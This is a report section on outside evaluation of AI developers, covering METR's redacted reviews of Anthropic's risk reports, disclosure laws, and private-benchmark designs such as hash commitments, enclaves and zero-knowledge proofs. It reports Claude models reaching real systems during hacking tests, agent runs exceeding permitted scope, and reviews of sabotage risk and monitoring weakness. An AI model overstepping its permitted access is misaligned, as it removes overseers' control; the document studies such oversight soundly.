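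Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). If faster AI development is dangerous, keeping such details secret benefits the public. But it also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell which reason decided any particular redaction.

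### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has seen much more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has. The terms differed between three projects in the autumn of 2026.

| Project | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days of API access | Could edit the draft |
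| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact the review or veto its publication |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information |

A reviewer who has read a document with and without its redactions can tell readers whether the redacted parts matter. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low. Anthropic published it with an outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which notes that METR had received the drafts with and without redactions.

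METR has disagreed with Anthropic despite having access to non-public material. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on this material as well as the public report, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly (METR, 2026).

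The October review shows that withheld material can change a reader's judgement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because the safeguards were strong. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, so readers learned of this effect without seeing the examples. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic announced around that time.

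Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal faults that a company has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling material for METR in August when it found transcripts that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

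All four incidents happened in environments built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An outsider could not have discovered the error from the scores alone.

### The November assessment

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the November assessment from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

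The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. By this measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The public evidence is therefore compatible with a slight or a large acceleration, and METR's narrower judgement relies partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

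METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Brinsa points out that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. For those models, the index depends on scores that Anthropic provided.

Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the acceleration from AI as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from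 the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close it was to 2, which Anthropic could have published without exposing any test material.

Evaluators with deeper access may face more redactions because they see more sensitive information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the four companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. For the November project, METR had unusually detailed access to Anthropic but could publish less of the information it found most useful.

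### Whether METR is an adequate check

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR is understaffed and not independent enough. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. It also discloses that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some laboratory staff.

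Anthropic has since loosened some of its control. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can still redact the evidence, as the November assessment shows.

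METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is evidence against the suspicion that it only approves what it sees, but the objection about authority remains. METR also works with many of the organisations that a reader might turn to for a second opinion. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and free use of their models, and it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office.

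In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Legislators could then examine it without Anthropic's permission and without having to disclose it to rival companies.

### What government evaluators publish

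The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes disclosed much more about the design of their joint test, published in June 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues examined whether agents mishandle sensitive data during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. The 12 tasks include preparing handover documents for new employees, processing refunds and booking flights. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

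The paper describes the scaffold, the tools for each type of task and the method of grading. A second language model plays the user, and the agent sometimes has to ask it for missing information. Most of the tools run on local copies of services such as GitLab, and many use publicly available software. Each task has 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, and a language model checks them against the transcript. The criteria name specific facts where possible. For example, the grader checks whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for software) rather than anything "sensitive".

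These details help readers interpret the scores. If an agent never sends an email, it cannot leak anything in one, so the graders mark the criterion about email leaks "not applicable" and leave it out of the safety score. If an agent gives up when only two of a task's ten safety criteria have applied, and it met both, its safety score is 100%, although it avoided most of the risks by failing at the task. The institutes therefore also track how often criteria do not apply.

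The two institutes agreed on the scenarios but built their test environments separately. In Korea's version, the agent calls a tool to consult the simulated user, while Singapore's scaffold alternates between the agent and the user. A result that appears in both versions probably does not depend on how one team wrote its software. Outsiders could build another version from the paper's description, but not an exact copy, because the Slack messaging tasks use a real workspace.

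This openness is easier because instructions for onboarding an employee are not dangerous and the institutes have no commercial secrets to protect in the test. But openness also exposes the scenarios to overfitting. Governments keep some other tests private, including CAISI's version of CVE-Bench.

### Legal duties

Laws in the European Union and California require developers to disclose information about their safety tests, but neither requires them to publish a test environment.

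The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must document their methods and results. They must give this documentation to the European AI Office on request but need not publish it. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model's API or source code. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

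A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For an agent, a sample can be a transcript. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information.

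Random samples prevent a developer from showing only its best runs, but five transcripts will often miss a rare problem. In AISI's hacking test, where 9 of 43 runs went beyond the permitted scope, five random transcripts would have had a 71% chance of including at least one of the nine. If a problem occurs in 1% of a large number of runs, the chance of seeing it in five transcripts is about 5%.

The main duties in California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release a new model of this kind, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency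 Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

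## Arrangements that keep some parts secret and publish others

Evaluators can publish part of a test and keep the rest secret, or keep all of it secret for a limited time. Outsiders still have to trust someone under every arrangement, though not always the evaluator.

### Private tasks, public design

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. They cite the SAT, an American university entrance exam, as a precedent. The exam's operator, the College Board, keeps the current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades in different demographic groups. People who have never seen the current questions can therefore judge whether the exam measures anything useful. For a coding test, the equivalent would be a study of whether agents with higher scores save programmers more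 time.

NIST's face recognition tests keep the images secret but publish reports that analyse the errors and any demographic bias. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards disclose less, describing only the broad categories of tasks and the general method. HELM, a collection of language model tests from Stanford University, publishes the prompts, outputs and scoring scripts for its 42 scenarios and withholds only material such as medical items protected by health data rules.

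Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring thresholds and the rule for combining results. They point to Chatbot Arena, where the prompts keep changing but the rating formula is fixed and public, so developers can optimise for it. If the formula is hidden, however, readers can't tell exactly what a higher score means.

The NIST precedent only partly fits language models. A face recognition vendor hands over its software, but a company that offers its model only through an API receives the tasks, and the evaluator has to trust the company not to keep them. Everyone else has to trust the evaluator's code, since a published design describes what the grader should do but not its bugs. The main drawback is upkeep. Truong and colleagues advise evaluators to rotate hidden tasks, generate new ones or limit models' exposure to them.

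*DEP* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement that hides only the answer key and the scoring code. Both stay on the evaluator's server, and users send in their models' outputs. Because the tasks are public, outsiders can look for faults in them, but developers can also solve them by hand and train on the solutions.

### A public sample with transcripts

CAISI advises evaluators to share transcripts so that other people can find problems the evaluators missed. The SWE-bench project, for example, keeps a public archive of logs from the agents on its leaderboard. After someone discovered that agents could find fixes in the code's version history, others searched the archive to see how much this had affected the results. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had been allowing.

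CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of a private test's tasks and holding back the rest. Suppose an evaluator releases 20 of 100 tasks, chosen at random, with their transcripts. A fault that affects ten of the 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of appearing in the sample, but a fault in a single task has only a 20% chance. The sample is therefore most likely to reveal widespread faults, which distort the score most.

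Publishing a sample works only if the sample is representative. ARC-AGI-3's public games are not representative, because the designers deliberately made them different from the hidden ones. An evaluator could also leave embarrassing tasks out of the sample. To prevent this, *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a public source of random numbers decide which items the evaluator must reveal.

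Publishing a representative sample of tasks gives developers realistic practice material, and the evaluator can no longer use those tasks as hidden ones. If an evaluator cannot share any transcripts, CAISI recommends publishing the test's configuration and the method for finding cheating in the transcripts. This takes little effort and reveals no tasks, but outsiders can check only the procedure, not the results.

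### Using a test once, then publishing it

An evaluator can also keep everything secret until the test is over. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a regular event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad:

1. The organisers invite people to submit difficult tasks, select some and seal them.
2. Developers commit to a final version of their model or agent before they know even what type of tasks to expect. They do know the input format, the time limits and the scoring rules.
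3. The organisers run all submissions with the same scaffold. If they find a bug in the grader, they announce it, fix it and rerun every submission.
4. They publish the scores, then the tasks and all the code.

The Animal-AI and Concordia contests also released their tasks afterwards, though entrants knew roughly what kind of task to expect. Publishing tasks later lets other people correct mistakes in them. Cruz and Aji cite a school mathematics test, GSM8K, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. After researchers removed faulty questions, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude.

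Outsiders have to trust the organisers only until publication. Cruz and Aji propose to reduce the risk further by having different groups choose the tasks, run the test and write the report, and by barring task authors from competing. They have not yet run such an event, and each one would need a new set of good tasks. It would also give weaker evidence about models that run on their developers' computers, since a company could change its model after committing to a version. The organisers could repeat some tasks to detect changes, but Cruz and Aji would still report these models separately.

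Replacing the tasks also makes scores hard to compare over time, because the new tasks may be easier or harder. The organisers could rerun earlier winners on the new tasks, but only if their models are still available.

They could also replace only some of the tasks. If they replace the oldest 20 of 100 tasks each round, consecutive rounds share 80 tasks, which allows a direct comparison. But each task stays in use for five rounds, so a company that enters every round will have received the oldest tasks four times before. Replacing 50 tasks each round would reduce this to once, but consecutive rounds would share only 50 tasks.

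PeerBench, a prototype of a shared testing platform by Wohnig and colleagues, tests each model once on every task in a changing pool and publishes tasks when it retires them. Developers can have a new model scored immediately, but a developer may already have received some of the tasks when one of its earlier models took the test. The score becomes reliable only after those tasks have left the pool. The alternative is to test all models on the same day with unused tasks, which is fairer but makes developers wait.

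The way evaluators choose replacements can also distort comparisons. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models, A and B, that each solve half of all possible tasks. If the evaluator selects only tasks that A solves and B fails, A will score 100% and B 0%. Evaluators who keep a test difficult by picking tasks that current models fail create a milder form of this bias, which favors newer models.

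### Publishing the generator and hiding the seeds

If a program can generate the environments, an evaluator can publish the program and hide only the seeds, the numbers that determine which environments it produces. The Obstacle Tower Challenge used hidden seeds to test agents on new towers, although it also withheld the source code until the contest ended. Once the evaluator reveals the seeds, anyone can rebuild the exact test. New environments take almost no work to produce. Their average difficulty stays the same as long as the generator doesn't change, so scores from different years are easier to compare than scores on handwritten tasks.

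The seed must have too many possible values for a developer to try them all. A 16-bit seed allows only 65,536 environments, so a developer could generate and solve every one in advance, whereas a 64-bit seed allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Fresh seeds prevent an agent from memorising the test, but the agent can still learn patterns in the generator's output. If a maze generator always puts the exit far from the entrance, an agent can learn to search far from the entrance first. In the noise-removal experiment by Ai and colleagues, the agents that could read the signal generator's code kept more than half of their advantage on new signals of the same types. They lost nearly all of it only on new types of signal.

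An evaluator could also cheat by trying many seeds and keeping those that suit a favoured agent. Drawing the seed in a public lottery after all developers have submitted their final agents can prevent this. Nobody can know the seed beforehand, so the evaluator has no secret to leak. Someone still has to build a good generator, which is manageable for mazes and simple games but much harder for office work or software repair, where realistic variety is difficult to program.

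### A neutral body with permanently private tests

ICLR, a machine learning conference, proposed a discussion session in 2026 on "private-only benchmarks", which evaluators would run under controlled conditions, continually refresh and never release. Private tasks can still leak through an API or draw on published material, so the announcement's claim that "contamination becomes impossible by design" is too strong.

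Wohnig and colleagues object that the curator of a permanently private test alone decides on access, tasks and scoring, and that the test may stagnate when interest fades. They suggest that a neutral body, such as NIST or the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, host the test with funding from modest entry fees and public money. A board with rotating members from several institutions would oversee the test and publish statistics on its topics and difficulty. Wohnig and colleagues would still publish every task after retiring it.

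NIST is setting up a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks concern image analysis, not agents. According to NIST's *FAQs*, participation is voluntary, and NIST gives everyone the same data, metrics and scoring.

A government institute that admits vetted reviewers is probably the best available choice for content that is too dangerous to publish even later, although the public has to trust the institute completely and a fault in its test could go undetected for years.

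### Proving that a test has not changed

A hash commitment lets an evaluator prove later that a secret test stayed the same. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Before testing, pack the tasks, the world files, the grader and any seeds into one archive, E, and generate a long random number, r, called a salt.
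2. Publish c = H(r ‖ E), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that r and E are joined end to end.
3. Run the test.
4. Later, publish r and E. Anyone can now calculate H(r ‖ E) and check that it equals c.

Without the salt, outsiders could test guesses about the contents. An answer key for 20 yes-or-no questions has only about a million possible versions (2²⁰). If the evaluator published an unsalted hash of the answer key, anyone could quickly hash every version and find the match. A 256-bit salt makes this impossible in practice. Cruz and Aji would publish the hash of an encrypted archive instead, which also prevents guessing.

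If the codes match, E existed before the test and has not changed since. A match does not show that the test is sound, because a faulty grader can also be hashed. It also does not show that the test was unseen, since the evaluator could have sent E to a favoured company beforehand. The evaluator could also have scored the agents on different files, which outsiders would discover only by running the test again. An evaluator who publishes commitments to several versions can later reveal whichever is most convenient, so there should be only one commitment, announced where everyone can see it.

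If the evaluator publishes a single hash for the whole archive, they must reveal everything or nothing, but a separate salt and hash for each task lets them reveal a few tasks and keep the rest secret. In PeerBench's similar design, reviewers check small random portions of each live test against its commitment, and everyone else can check the whole test after it is retired. If the material is dangerous, the evaluator can give r and E only to a vetted reviewer, who can then confirm that they match the commitment. Commitments take almost no effort to make, so there is little reason not to use them.

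### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave allows a test to run without the developer seeing the tasks or the evaluator seeing the model. It is a protected area of a computer in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The processor also signs a hash of the software running inside the enclave, using a secret key the manufacturer built into the processor. Both parties check this signature before uploading anything. The enclave then runs the model on the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

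For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud computers and tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores without the enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. This type of enclave required ordinary processors, which cost about 22 times as much as the graphics chip, and the enclave itself multiplied that cost by 2.2, so the test cost nearly 50 times as much in total. The model also had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on graphics chips to be much cheaper.

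Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test with such a chip in August. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside evaluators, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an Nvidia H100. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

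Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia's figures for the chip. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacle. Each party may want to hide parts of its code, but hidden code could copy the other party's secrets out of the enclave. To prevent this, Trask and colleagues let each party black out sections of code if software confirms that those sections use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

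The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to allow some code that it could not inspect. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that checked the chip's signature. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against the user, but here the evaluators also had to trust Google, the company they were hiding their prompts from. The arrangement was still a clear improvement on sending the prompts through an ordinary API.

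The pilot tested replies to prompts, not agents. For an agent test, the files, tools and grader would also have to run inside the enclave, or exchange messages with it through a tightly controlled connection. Agents that need the open internet would be particularly hard to test this way. Large models are also a problem because they need many linked chips, and the pilot used only one. A flaw in the enclave could expose both parties' secrets. Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating a test on several makers' enclaves lets readers choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one of these enclaves could then cause a leak.

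### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. The company first commits to the weights, much as an evaluator commits to a test. It then converts the model's calculation into a long list of equations and generates a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof within seconds. Unlike an enclave, the proof does not require trusting a chip maker, but generating it takes far longer than running the model.

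*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to test results. The longest running time it reported was for a language model with only 250,000 parameters, which needed a separate proof for each token it generated. Each proof took 46 minutes, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours to prove unless several computers shared the work.

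Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, on Llama 2. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove that a model reaches a stated score on text chosen by an auditor, but its figure covers only some of the model's operations. The other figures below come from a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The systems ran on different hardware and at different security levels, so the comparison is rough.

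| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes per run of the model |
| zkLLM | Not named | 13 billion | 13 minutes for a 2,048-token prompt |
| zkLLMPoT | Not named | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens of text |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 174 tokens per minute |
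| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |

At DeepProve's speed, proving an agent run with a million generated tokens would take four days, even for a model as small as GPT-2. At the speed the company Attestable reports, it would take about five hours for a far larger model. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) concluded that the method still needed research before companies could use it on their most advanced models, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs. Attestable's figure suggests this may change soon. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a shortcut that takes milliseconds to check but gives up the full cryptographic guarantee.

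The results of agent tests are harder to prove because the environment does part of the computation. South and colleagues note that if a model writes code and the company wants to keep that code private, the proof also has to show that the code ran correctly. In an agent test, the same requirement applies to every command the agent runs. A more practical option is to prove only the model's part and trust the evaluator to run the environment.

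A proof is also only as useful as the test it is based on. South and colleagues explain that a company could identify a private test by its hash and prove that a new model scores higher on it than an old one. But readers who know nothing else about the test would not know what had improved.

### Storing the other agents

In a multi-agent test, the evaluator's sealed archive must also include the other agents' weights, prompts and scaffolds, and a record of which agent played in which seat. This is easy when the evaluator has copies of the agents. Melting Pot's background agents are files that anyone can rerun, and the Concordia contest used Gemma 2, whose weights are public.

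If a co-player runs on a company's API, the evaluator can commit to its prompt but not to the model behind it. The company may later change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the test exactly. Cruz and Aji's repeated tasks could reveal such a change but could not restore the original model.

A co-player often appears in several scenarios, so a transcript from a public scenario can reveal how it will behave in a hidden one. The evaluator should therefore use different co-players in the public and hidden scenarios. Using opponents only once works well in contests between rivals, which bring new opponents each time, but comparing results across years requires a fixed group of opponents that developers can eventually learn to beat.

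A generator can create co-players by drawing their traits at random, such as how readily they cooperate or forgive, but developers may still learn the range of characters it can produce. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs need more computing resources with each added co-player, because the enclave has to hold every secret agent and the proof has to cover every agent whose behaviour is in doubt.

The table compares the arrangements. Hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent overfitting by themselves, so evaluators need to combine them with one of the other arrangements.

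| Arrangement | Resists overfitting | Can be audited | Allows comparison over time | Protects dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks, public design | Yes, until tasks leak or scores reveal too much | Design only | Yes, while the tasks stay the same | Yes |
| Public sample with transcripts | Yes, on the hidden tasks | Partly; best for widespread faults | Yes, on the hidden tasks | Only in the hidden part |
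| Use once, then publish | Yes | Fully, after the test | Poorly, unless old agents can be rerun | No |
| Public generator, secret seeds | Prevents memorising, but not tuning to the generator | Fully, once the seeds are public | Yes, while the generator stays the same | No |
| Neutral body, permanently private | Yes, if the body runs the models itself | Only by people the body admits | Yes, but less so after each refresh | Yes |
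| Hash commitment | No | Shows that files are unchanged, once revealed | Shows whether two tests used the same files | Yes, until the files are revealed |
| Secure enclave | Yes, if it releases few details | Shows which software ran, not whether the test is sound | Yes, because tasks can be reused | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Shows that the calculation is correct, not that the test is sound | Shows which model and test produced a score | Yes, if the proof hides the tasks |
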